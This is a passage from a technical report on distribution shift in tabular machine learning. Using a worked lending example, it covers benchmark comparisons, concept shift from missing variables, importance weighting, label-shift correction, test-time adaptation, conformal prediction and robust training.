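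To pick a model, an analyst needs to compare well-tuned models on one shift. TableShift's published accuracies allow this for individual tasks, and the results vary by task. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is about 0.92 across all 19 methods on the college task. It is about 0.45 across the 11 methods with results on the school task, though most of the differences between methods in the new schools are small enough to be chance. Among WhyShift's tuned models, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 3.1 points in Mississippi (80.0% against 76.9%) but trailed it by 5.7 points in Hawaii (71.2% against 76.9%).

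Liu and colleagues attribute the weak fits to concept shift. The seven shifts they studied support this only loosely. The two shifts dominated by changed features have the best fits, but among the other five, the taxi task has both the largest share of concept shift and the highest $R^2$.

### Why the two benchmarks blame different causes

TableShift and WhyShift also seem to disagree about what causes the losses. TableShift tentatively suggests that losses not explained by label proportions come mainly from covariate shift, based on a correlation of 0.99 between its measures of covariate and concept shift. As noted earlier, though, its concept-shift measure can't detect pure concept shift. Nearly all of the correlation also comes from two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions on both measures, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either.

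WhyShift's method uses labels from the deployment population, so its evidence on concept shift is stronger. But much of what WhyShift calls concept shift may be what TableShift calls label shift. The share of people earning at least $50,000 falls from 41.1% in California to 10.6% in Puerto Rico. TableShift would record this as a large change in label proportions, while WhyShift attributes most of the resulting loss to concept shift. The largest losses in TableShift also came with large changes in label proportions, so the two benchmarks may partly be describing the same thing.

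The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the WhyShift benchmark to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. As in the original study, concept shift was the most common type, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Because it revises the same work, it is better seen as an extension of that study than as independent confirmation.

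### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out important variables. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, whereas a few census answers leave out much of what determines someone's income. If $U$ is a missing variable, the relationship that a model can learn is

$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X=x, U=u)\,P(U=u \mid X=x).$$

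This can change even if $P(Y \mid X, U)$ stays the same, because people with features $x$ may now have different values of $U$.

In the report's original example of concept shift, low earners' default rate rose from 25% to 37%. Suppose that low earners with secure jobs default at a rate of 10% and those with insecure jobs at 40%. If half of them have insecure jobs, the overall rate is 25%. If the insecure share rises to 90%, the overall rate becomes $0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 37\%$, even though the rate within each group stays the same. A lender that recorded only income would see concept shift. If it also recorded job security, it would see the same change as covariate shift.

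*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) studies hidden confounders, which are missing variables that influence both the features and the label. If a missing variable $U$ affects the label only through the features, a change in $U$ produces covariate shift. If $U$ affects the features only through the label, a change in $U$ produces label shift. A confounder affects both directly, so a change in it can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once.

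In a simulation with data from several environments, such as different states, the label rose with the feature within every environment. A linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because a hidden variable differed between environments. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to generalise across environments, including VREx and group DRO, behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the feature's average and spread, recovered the correct direction. Adding a column related to the hidden variable improved predictions further.

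Reddy and colleagues' argument could also explain a result they cite from Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 tabular datasets. Models that used every column did better, both before and after the shift, than models that used only the causes of the label. This is surprising if causal relationships are more stable than other patterns, because models that use only causes should then cope better with shift. Columns that don't cause the label can still carry information about missing causes. For instance, a lender may not know whose job is insecure, but late phone payments could be a sign of it. Such columns could also help simply because they predict the label well and change little between places, so the result doesn't prove that confounding is responsible.

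*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also attributes concept shift in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders. It tests 7,650 shifts between places in WhyShift's three census datasets. Its method encodes each row with a language model and can add written information about the place, which may help make up for variables missing from the table.

The Maryland experiment supports the missing-variable explanation most clearly because Cai and colleagues removed the variable themselves. In ordinary data, an analyst can't tell from labels alone whether a hidden variable changed or people truly began to behave differently. The analyst can test a suspected variable by adding it and checking whether the concept-shift term shrinks, but a smaller loss can have other explanations, as in the Puerto Rico case.

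### Attributing the loss to columns and mechanisms

Some methods divide the performance loss more finely. *Why Did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) attributes a change in performance to shifts in the separate mechanisms that generate the data, such as how income is distributed or how repayment depends on it. It treats the mechanisms as players in a cooperative game and uses Shapley values to divide the total change among them.

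Such a division is necessary because the effect of one change depends on the others. Suppose that the original lender's low-income share rises from 50% to 80% and that low earners' default rate rises from 25% to 37%. The error rate of a model that predicts repayment for everyone rises from 15% to $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 37\% = 30.6\%$. If the applicant mix changes first, it adds 6 points and the change in repayment then adds 9.6. In the reverse order, repayment adds 6 points and the mix adds 9.6. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns 7.8 points to each. The method of Cai and colleagues would assign 8.2 points to concept shift and 7.4 to changed features, so even exact data don't determine a single correct division.

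A causal approach needs to know which variables influence which. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe earlier work by Budhathoki and colleagues that starts from a known causal graph and writes each distribution as a product of mechanisms,

$$P(V_1, \dots, V_d) = \prod_j P(V_j \mid \text{direct causes of } V_j).$$

One method uses a causal graph to split the joint distribution into mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. It replaces some of the training mechanisms with their test versions and measures how much the joint distribution changes. If the graph is wrong or omits a variable, the method may attribute the shift to the wrong mechanism.

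Kulinski and Inouye look for a simple rule that turns the old data into something close to the new data. One version changes only a few columns, and another divides the rows into clusters and moves each cluster by a fixed amount. A lender might learn that incomes fell by 3,000 among young applicants and stayed the same among older ones. This is easier to understand than 200 separate column tests, but it doesn't show how much each change reduced the model's accuracy.

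Average losses can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If a model's error rises by 20 points for 5% of patients and stays the same for the rest, the overall error rises by only one point. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia et al., 2025) therefore searches for subgroups with unacceptably large losses, then tests whether shifts in particular variables explain those losses. In its experiments on real data, acting on this diagnosis reduced the losses in the affected groups.

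## Correcting a model with data from the new setting

A model that has lost accuracy can often recover some of it with data from the new setting. Features usually arrive long before labels, so several methods use only unlabelled rows. In place of labels, they rely on the assumption that one part of the distribution has stayed the same. Even a few dozen labelled rows allow weaker assumptions.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

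Under covariate shift, the lender's old records still correctly show how people with given features behave, but they contain the wrong mix of people. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving some records more weight. Shimodaira analysed the method in the 2000 paper that introduced the term "covariate shift".

The aim is to minimise the average loss under $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y \mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

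Covariate shift means that $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$, gives

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

This is an average over $P$, so the analyst can estimate it from old labelled rows. The importance weight $w(x)$ depends only on the features, so estimating it requires no new labels.

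In the covariate-shift version of the lending example, the low-income share rises from 50% to 80%. The weight is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for low earners and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for high earners. A model that predicts repayment for everyone was wrong on 5% of the old high earners and 25% of the old low earners. Its weighted error is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 25\% = 21\%,$$

which is its true error among the new applicants. The lender has this figure before any of the new loans falls due.

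With many columns, the analyst can get the weights from a classifier that tells old rows from new ones. If there are $n_P$ old rows and $n_Q$ new ones, and the classifier gives a row the probability $\pi(x)$ of being new, then

$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} .$$

With 1,000 rows of each kind, 800 of the 1,300 low earners are new. That makes $\pi = 0.615$ and the weight 1.6, as before.

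Weighting makes the results noisier, because they depend mostly on the rows with large weights. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

For 10,000 old rows, half in each income band, it is $10{,}000^2/13{,}600$, so they are worth about 7,350 rows from the new mix.

Weighting can reduce the effective sample size much more when $P$ and $Q$ barely overlap. If students were 1% of the old applicants and are 50% of the new ones, each student in the old table gets a weight of 50 and everyone else about 0.5. The effective sample size of the 10,000 rows is then only about 400. If the old table contains no students, there are no student rows to weight, and the method in effect assumes that students behave like everyone else.

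Analysts often cap the largest weights. Shimodaira considered raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Both methods reduce noise but make the weighted mix less accurate. In the lending example, taking the square root of each weight increases the effective sample size to 9,000, but low earners then make up only 67% of the weighted table instead of 80%.

Even with good overlap, a flexible model may gain little from weighting. A tree that splits on income learns default rates of 5% and 25% with or without weights, because weighting changes how much each income band counts but not the default rate within it. Weighting matters more when the model is too simple. A model that must give everyone the same probability would predict 15% without weights and 21% with them. Shimodaira showed that if the model can represent the true relationship, unweighted training works better in large samples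 because weighting only adds noise.

Real models fall between these extremes. Reweighting made Cai and colleagues' random forest much more accurate when young people were overrepresented in its training data. A random forest is flexible, but this one had few older people to learn from and probably could not fit them well without the extra weight.

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) points out that a tabular foundation model has no training loss on the user's table to reweight. The analyst can change the mix of labelled rows instead. Keeping all 5,000 low earners and a random quarter of the 5,000 high earners leaves 6,250 rows, 80% of them low earners.

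### Label-shift estimation and correction

Under label shift, the analyst first has to estimate the new label proportions, a task González and colleagues call quantification. The obvious approach, "classify and count", is to run a classifier on the new rows and use the share assigned to each label as the estimate. This estimate is usually wrong unless the classifier is perfect.

Suppose the lender has a classifier that also uses credit history and flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of those who repay. When 15% of applicants default, it flags $0.15 \times 80\% + 0.85 \times 10\% = 20.5\%$ of applicants. It now flags 24.7%. Neither figure is the default rate, but the lender can use the change between them to estimate the new default rate.

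Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed a correction in 2018. Label shift leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ unchanged, and the classifier's output $\hat Y$ depends only on $X$, so $P(\hat Y \mid Y)$ is unchanged too. For every predicted label $i$,

$$q(\hat Y = i) = \sum_j P(\hat Y = i \mid Y = j)\,q(Y = j).$$

The analyst can measure the left-hand side on new unlabelled rows and the conditional probabilities on old held-out rows. They form a confusion matrix $C$, and solving the equations gives the new proportions as $C^{-1}$ times the vector of predicted shares. With two labels, the solution is

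$$\text{default rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.247 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 21\% .$$

The classifier must distinguish the labels, but its probabilities need not be accurate. With 1,000 new applicants, the estimate above has a standard error of about 1.9 points, ignoring any error in the two rates. A cruder classifier that flags every low earner would catch 83.3% of defaulters but also flag 44.1% of those who repay. It would give the same estimate of 21%, but because its two rates are closer together, the denominator is smaller and the standard error rises to 4.0 points. If the two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and the formula could not be used.

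The second step corrects each prediction. By Bayes' rule,

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,q(y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} .$$

For two labels, this multiplies the old odds by the change in the overall odds. The default rate rises from 15% to 21%, so the factor is

$$\frac{0.21/0.79}{0.15/0.85} = 1.506 .$$

High earners' odds of default rise from $0.05/0.95 = 0.0526$ to 0.0793, a probability of 7.3%. Low earners' odds rise from 0.333 to 0.502, a probability of 33.4%. These are the true rates in the label-shift example, and the lender found them without new repayment records.

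An older alternative, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, needs accurate probabilities but no confusion matrix. It corrects the predictions using a guess at the new rate, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. With income as the only feature, the first round gives 15.5%, and later rounds slowly raise the estimate to 21%.

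Numerical labels have no confusion matrix, but the analyst can divide them into ranges. To create artificial label shifts for pretraining TAFFY, Li and colleagues divide each numerical label's range into ten bins, treat the bins as classes and apply the same Bayes formula.

Foundation models may need the correction more than other models. Lee reports in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* that TabPFN leans towards the most common label in the training rows. Lee's remedy, DistPFN, rescales each prediction to give less weight to the training label proportions and more to the model's own output for that row. It needs no retraining, and Lee found larger gains under stronger shifts. But the basic version does not estimate the new proportions, so it would give a high earner the same probability of default whether the overall default rate had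 risen to 21% or stayed at 15%, although that probability cannot be correct in both cases.

### When the assumption is wrong

Importance weighting and label-shift estimation can give very different answers from the same unlabelled rows. The table shows the results of both methods for each version of the lending example, using a classifier that flags low income. The true default rate is 21% in every row of the table.

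| Actual shift | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 21% | 91.5% |
| Label shift | 15.5% | 21% |
| Concept shift | 15% | 15% |

The 91.5% comes from treating a 30-point rise in the share of low earners as evidence of defaults. Defaulters are only moderately more likely than others to have a low income, so label shift could explain the rise only if nearly everyone defaulted. Correcting the predictions with this estimate would give high earners a 76% probability of default and low earners 95%, although their true rates are still 5% and 25%. The opposite mistake, using importance weighting under label shift, does less harm here because it only applies the old rates to a slightly different mix of people.

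Unlabelled rows can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is wrong. If it holds, every classifier should imply the same default rate, apart from sampling error. If a lender's income flag implies a rate of 91% and its credit-history model implies 30%, something other than the default rate has changed. González and colleagues tested quantification methods on simulated shifts. Many methods that worked well under label shift did not work well under other types, and none was robust to every type tested.

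No such check exists for pure concept shift, because the new applications look the same whether low earners' default rate has stayed at 25% or risen to 37%. Any correction based only on the applications will be wrong in at least one of these cases. Better models do not remove this limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) summarises its author's study of networks like TabPFN, in which even the networks' internal calculations did not reveal concept shift when the features' distribution stayed the same.

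### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model to the unlabelled rows it is currently predicting. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe several common training signals. One is the entropy of a prediction,

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y ,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. The best-known method, TENT, updates part of a neural network to lower the entropy of its predictions. Other methods make the network give consistent answers for altered copies of the same input.

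Researchers developed most of these methods for images, where a clear photograph usually has one right label and an uncertain prediction suggests that the model may be wrong. In tabular data, uncertainty may be correct. If 25% of low earners default, making a model more certain about each of them makes its predicted probabilities less accurate. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal features of networks trained on home-equity credit data and on images of digits. The digits clustered by label, but the borrowers did not. The paper attributes this to hidden variables that give similar borrowers different labels.

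Methods that adapt a model using altered copies of the data also have problems with tables, because changing a borrower's income may change the risk of lending to them, whereas slightly rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows. In *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, CoTTA, with random changes to the rows. On a diabetes task, accuracy fell from 60.8% without adaptation to 60.5% with the mildest changes and 54.7% with the strongest.

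Entropy is also lowest when the network confidently gives every row the same label. On TableShift's hypertension task, TENT lowered an MLP's accuracy from 58.8% to 41.7%, and the adapted network predicted "no" for nearly everyone.

AdapTable changes the model's predictions but not its parameters, so it also works with boosted trees. It processes new rows in batches of 64. For each column, it calculates how far the new values lie from the training average. A small neural network uses these differences to set each row's temperature, a number that divides the model's scores. A temperature above 1 makes the prediction less certain. AdapTable then ranks the rows in the batch by the uncertainty of their adjusted predictions. It makes the original predictions less certain for the most uncertain quarter and more certain for the least uncertain quarter.

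Next, AdapTable estimates the batch's label proportions. It divides each original prediction by the training proportions, rescales the result to add up to 1, averages over the batch and mixes in a running estimate from earlier batches. It then applies the Bayes correction with the estimated proportions and averages the corrected and uncorrected predictions.

This estimate can be far off when the model predicts poorly. In the original lending example, with no shift at all, dividing by the training proportions turns the predictions of 5% and 25% into 23% and 65%. For the first batch, the estimated default rate is about 45%, while the true rate is 15%. Ignoring the temperatures, AdapTable would then predict 12% for high earners and 43% for low earners. The error shrinks as the model gets better at separating the labels, but a lender that sets interest rates from these probabilities should check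 them first.

Kim and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each label, and macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Adapting an MLP with AdapTable raised its scores on all six TableShift tasks. Macro F1 rose from 38.2% to 64.5% on home-equity credit, but only from 77.3% to 78.6% on voting.

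Both measures reward a method for predicting the rarer label more often. On the childhood lead task, the original MLP had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, as it would if it predicted "no" for every child. AdapTable raised this to 69.2%, which shows that the model's probabilities contained useful information that the 50% cut-off had hidden. Lowering the cut-off might have achieved much of this gain, but the main comparison does not include that method. With CatBoost, AdapTable left balanced accuracy on home-equity credit almost unchanged (65.4% to 65.5%) and lowered it on voting (80.4% to 79.6%).

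Zhou and colleagues' method, FTAT, needs the original label proportions but not the training data. It estimates the new proportions from confident predictions only, then corrects them with a matrix that resembles a confusion matrix. Since it has no labels, it fills each row of the matrix with the average prediction for the examples that the model assigns to one label. If the model is overconfident, the matrix is wrong too.

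FTAT also updates the network by lowering entropy, but it leaves out rows whose predictions differ too much from those of their neighbours in the batch. To avoid choosing a single learning rate, it runs several copies of the network with different rates and averages their predictions. The table shows the results, in percent, for an MLP before and after adaptation.

| TableShift task | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
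|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 54.4 → 64.1 | 58.3 → 63.6 | 40.0 → 67.8 |
| Voting | 79.1 → 80.1 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 84.2 → 83.4 |
| Public health insurance | 65.8 → 72.4 | 70.7 → 65.3 | 66.2 → 80.8 |
| School exercises | 55.9 → 60.2 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 66.4 → 66.9 |
| Diabetes | 60.8 → 61.7 | 60.6 → 61.5 | 51.2 → 59.3 |
| Hypertension | 58.8 → 62.2 | 61.7 → 56.4 | 55.5 → 73.8 |

Accuracy rose on every task, by 4.3 points on average. Average F1 rose by 11.4 points, but average balanced accuracy rose by only 0.4. Much of this difference comes from the hypertension task, where about 58.4% of the deployment rows are positive. A model that predicted positive for every row would have an F1 of 73.7% on this task, almost the same as FTAT's. The adapted model probably predicts positive much more often without being much better at distinguishing people with hypertension from those without it.

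A later method by He and Shi, in *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation*, doesn't need the original label proportions either. It estimates the old and new proportions, then brings the network's internal features for new rows closer to those for rows that resemble the training data. He and Shi report better results than FTAT and the image methods on most measures across five TableShift tasks. But matching internal features can't correct a changed relationship between the input features and the label, and the limit on unlabelled data still applies to all these methods.

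### Using a few labelled rows

Once some labels arrive, the lender can observe a change in behaviour directly. Suppose low earners' default rate has risen from 25% to 37%, and 12 of the first 32 new low earners defaulted. Refitting on these 32 rows alone gives an estimate of 37.5%, but its standard error is about 8.5 points. Pooling them with 5,000 old low earners, of whom 1,250 defaulted, gives $1{,}262/5{,}032 = 25.1\%$, so the new rows barely change the old estimate.

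The best mixture of the old rate and the rate in the new rows gives the new rows about two-thirds of the weight. Its typical error is 7 points, compared with 8.5 for the new rows alone and 12 for the old rate. The analyst would need to know the size of the change to find that mixture, so in practice the analyst has to choose the weight using further labelled rows from the new setting.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, describe the same trade-off with a classical bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Let $b$ be the new rows' share of the labelled data and $a$ the weight they get in training. With high probability, the trained model's error on $Q$ exceeds the lowest possible error for its class by at most

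$$4\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{b} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{1-b}} \; + \; 2(1-a)\,(D_X + D_{Y \mid X}).$$

Here $s$ shrinks as the total number of rows grows, $D_X$ measures the change in the features, and $D_{Y \mid X}$ is the lowest combined error that one model can achieve on both distributions. With 20,000 old rows and 32 new ones, weighting every row equally makes the square root 1. If the new rows get half the total weight instead, the shift term halves but the square root rises to 12.5. The bound is far too loose to calculate actual errors for neural networks, but it shows why the old data remain useful even when behaviour has changed.

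Fine-tuning, another compromise, starts from the old model's parameters and takes a few small training steps on the new rows. The number and size of the steps control how much the model changes. Boosted-tree programs can do something similar by adding a few trees that correct the old model's errors on the new rows.

Zeng and colleagues tested fine-tuning on their 7,650 shifts between American states, 2,550 for each of WhyShift's three census tasks. They wrote every row as text, with phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to turn each row's text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 rows from one state. Then they used 32 labelled rows from the other state to choose settings and another 32 to fine-tune the network.

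The comparison included boosted trees and robust training methods on the ordinary columns. Zeng and colleagues counted only the shifts where the best method beat the second best by more than one point of macro F1, to exclude trivial differences. The table gives the share of those shifts in which the network on embeddings came first.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | With 32 rows for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
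| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address a year earlier | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

On the insurance task, fine-tuning raised macro F1 by an average of 1.2 points across all shifts and 5.4 points across the 500 shifts with the most concept shift. On those 500, the fine-tuned network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. Updating the whole network worked about as well as updating a small set of added parameters.

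The comparison favours fine-tuning somewhat, because XGBoost could use the first 32 labelled rows to choose its settings but did not train on the other 32. Zeng and colleagues also tested the network without fine-tuning, using all 64 rows to choose its settings. Splitting the rows between choosing settings and fine-tuning was clearly better on the address and insurance tasks but only slightly better on income. The 32 rows for choosing settings contained equal numbers of each label, and collecting a balanced set like this can require labelling many more than 32 rows. A lender with a 15% default rate would need about 107 repayment records to find 16 defaulters.

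Embeddings help partly because they encode what the column names mean, so the method is unlikely to work as well on columns called "V1" and "V2". Written facts about each state had mixed effects. Economic information from Wikipedia raised the fine-tuned network's macro F1 on the insurance task by 1.4 points on average, but lowered it on the address task.

With a foundation model, it is quicker to add the new labelled rows to those the model reads before predicting. But pretraining on i.i.d. tables does little to make a model treat 32 recent rows differently from 5,000 old ones. Removing some old rows gives the new ones more influence but leaves a smaller table. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 250 rows from Puerto Rico suggests that it also helps to collect labels from the groups whose behaviour has changed most.

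Choosing the old rows most similar to each new case is riskier under drift because those rows may be out of date. *TabDivER* (2026) selects a more varied set. In its developers' tests on six TabReD datasets, it raised the AUC of TabPFN's second version from 0.904 to 0.909 but lowered TabICL's from 0.919 to 0.916.

Fine-tuning can also improve foundation models, though most of the evidence comes from i.i.d. data. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of TabPFN-3's 58 million parameters on each TabArena dataset and gained 25 Elo points, enough to win 54% of comparisons with the original model. Adjusting only about 13,000 parameters that control which rows the model treats as similar gained 26 points. Adding rows with labels guessed by the model gave no consistent benefit.

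TabArena's datasets have at least 748 rows, far more than the few dozen labels a lender might have soon after a shift. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that updating all parameters can overfit small tables, and *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found fine-tuning difficult with so little data. The second paper adds artificial rows from an estimated causal model, which made fine-tuning more stable in its tests. But if the causal model describes the population before the shift, the added rows will reflect that population's behaviour.

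### Prediction intervals under shift

The first version of conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and colleagues present fits a model on half of the labelled rows and calculates its absolute errors on the other half, the calibration rows. With $n$ calibration rows and a target coverage of $1-\delta$, the margin $\hat q$ around each prediction is the $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these errors. If the rows are exchangeable, the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q$ contains a new label with probability at least $1-\delta$, however poor the model is.

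Suppose the lender predicts how much each customer will owe next month. Its errors are spread evenly between $0 and $100 for high earners and between $0 and $400 for low earners. A margin of $320 then covers every high earner and 80% of low earners, which is 90% of customers if the two groups are the same size. If low earners become 80% of customers, the same margin covers $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 80\% = 84\%$.

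Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses importance weights to restore the coverage. Imagine the calibration rows and one new row in a single list, with nothing to show which is new. If the rows are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the row's weight $w$. The margin for a new row $x$ is therefore the smallest $m$ for which

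$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}[S_i \le m]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $S_i$ is the error on calibration row $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[S_i \le m]$ is 1 if that error is at most $m$ and 0 otherwise. With many calibration rows and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the margin rises to $350. It covers all high earners and 87.5% of low earners, which brings coverage back to 90%.

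The guarantee is again at least $1-\delta$, but it now requires exact weights and an unchanged $P(Y \mid X)$. It also holds only on average over all customers, and low earners still have less than 90% coverage in this example. For label shift, the weights depend on the label instead. To build a classifier's prediction set, we then test each possible label with its own weight, which is $0.21/0.15 = 1.4$ for default and $0.79/0.85 = 0.93$ for repayment.

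Poor overlap makes the intervals very wide. If students go from 1% to 50% of customers and one of the 100 calibration rows is a student, a new student has a weight of 50 and the calibration rows have a total weight of 100. The left-hand side is then at most $100/150$, or about 67%, so no finite margin reaches 90% and the interval is infinite. Although inconvenient, the infinite interval shows the lender that the old data cannot support a prediction for students.

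There is no such warning under concept shift. If low earners' errors now range up to $500, the $350 margin covers only 70% of low earners and 76% of all customers, but the weights and the intervals stay the same.

With labelled rows from the new setting, the analyst can calibrate the old model's margin on those rows, without using weights or retraining the model. The ordinary guarantee holds under any type of shift, provided that the new labelled rows are exchangeable with later ones. Nine rows are enough for a finite 90% margin, because $\lceil 0.9 \times 10 \rceil = 9$, so the margin is the largest of the nine errors. But the 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With nine rows, the coverage of any one margin typically varies by about nine points, so the lender should recalibrate as more labels arrive.

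## Training a model for shifts not yet seen

Sometimes no rows from $Q$ are available. A lender that has not yet opened branches in a new region must rely on old data and an assumption about how the new customers will differ. It might assume that known groups will change in size, that causal relationships will hold when other patterns do not, or that past drift will continue. Each assumption leads to a different training method. The baseline for these methods is a well-tuned ordinary model, which is hard to beat. On both TableShift and WhyShift, methods designed for shift did no better than boosted trees.

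### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss under $P$ with the largest average loss over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of distributions near $P$:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}} \; L_Q(f),$$

where $L_Q(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on rows from $Q$. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains only $P$, this is ordinary training. A larger set protects against more shifts, but the model also has to prepare for many that will never happen.

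Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs rows divided into known groups. It minimises the worst-case loss over all mixtures $\sum_k q_k P_k$ of the group distributions $P_k$. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest group loss.

Suppose that 10% of a lender's customers are self-employed, and that it can choose between two models.

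| | Error, salaried | Error, self-employed | Overall, 10% self-employed | Overall, 40% self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 11% | 14% |

Ordinary training chooses A because its average error is lower. Group DRO chooses B because its error on its worst group is 20%, compared with 40% for A. The two models have equal overall error when 20% of customers are self-employed. Below that share, the lender doesn't need B's protection, and B makes more errors overall than A. At a share of 10%, it makes 2.5 more errors per hundred customers.

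Model B is more stable because its two error rates are closer together. When the self-employed share rises by 30 points, A's overall error rises by $0.3 \times 35 = 10.5$ points and B's by $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove the general version. A change in group shares can alter the average loss by at most

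$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k| \times (\text{highest group loss} - \text{lowest group loss}),$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the old and new shares of group $k$. The bound assumes that nothing changes within the groups. If self-employed people begin to behave differently, B may no longer be the safer choice.

To train a model this way, a program starts with equal group weights and repeats two steps. It multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. With $\eta = 0.1$ and two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 0.7, the weights move from 50% each to 48.8% and 51.2% in the first round. If the losses stayed the same for 20 rounds, the group with the higher loss would have 73% of the weight.

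A model can fit the training rows of a small group closely and still do badly on new rows from that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the loss of a group with $n_k$ rows. With $C = 5$, this adds 0.5 for a group of 100 rows and 0.05 for a group of 10,000.

### Reweighting rows without groups

If the table doesn't record the relevant groups, DRO can reweight individual rows instead. The set for conditional value at risk (CVaR) contains every reweighting that multiplies each row's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. The worst of these puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of rows with the highest losses. With ten rows and $\alpha = 0.2$, the objective is the average of the two largest losses.

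The chi-squared set limits the total amount of reweighting. It contains every $Q$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2\right] \le \rho ,$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ changes a row's probability. The worst average loss in this set equals

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\right]}\right\}.$$

Rows with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing, and squaring gives the largest losses extra influence. This form contains only averages over training rows, so gradient descent can minimise it.

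If the loss counted wrong predictions, the lender would not have chosen model B with either set. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth of customers includes everyone the model gets wrong, so the CVaR objective is $8.5/20 = 42.5\%$ for A and $11/20 = 55\%$ for B. For the chi-squared set with $\rho = 0.125$, the worst-case error is $e + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for a model with ordinary error $e$, which gives 22.4% for A and 26.6% for B. Both objectives rise with the ordinary error, so they rank the models as ordinary training does.

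Models are usually trained with the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily and can change the ranking. But a row can have a high loss without belonging to a neglected group. In the original lending example, a quarter of low earners default, and it's impossible to tell which ones from income alone. Giving those defaulters extra weight makes the model overestimate the risk of all low earners.

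### Foundation models and groups nobody recorded

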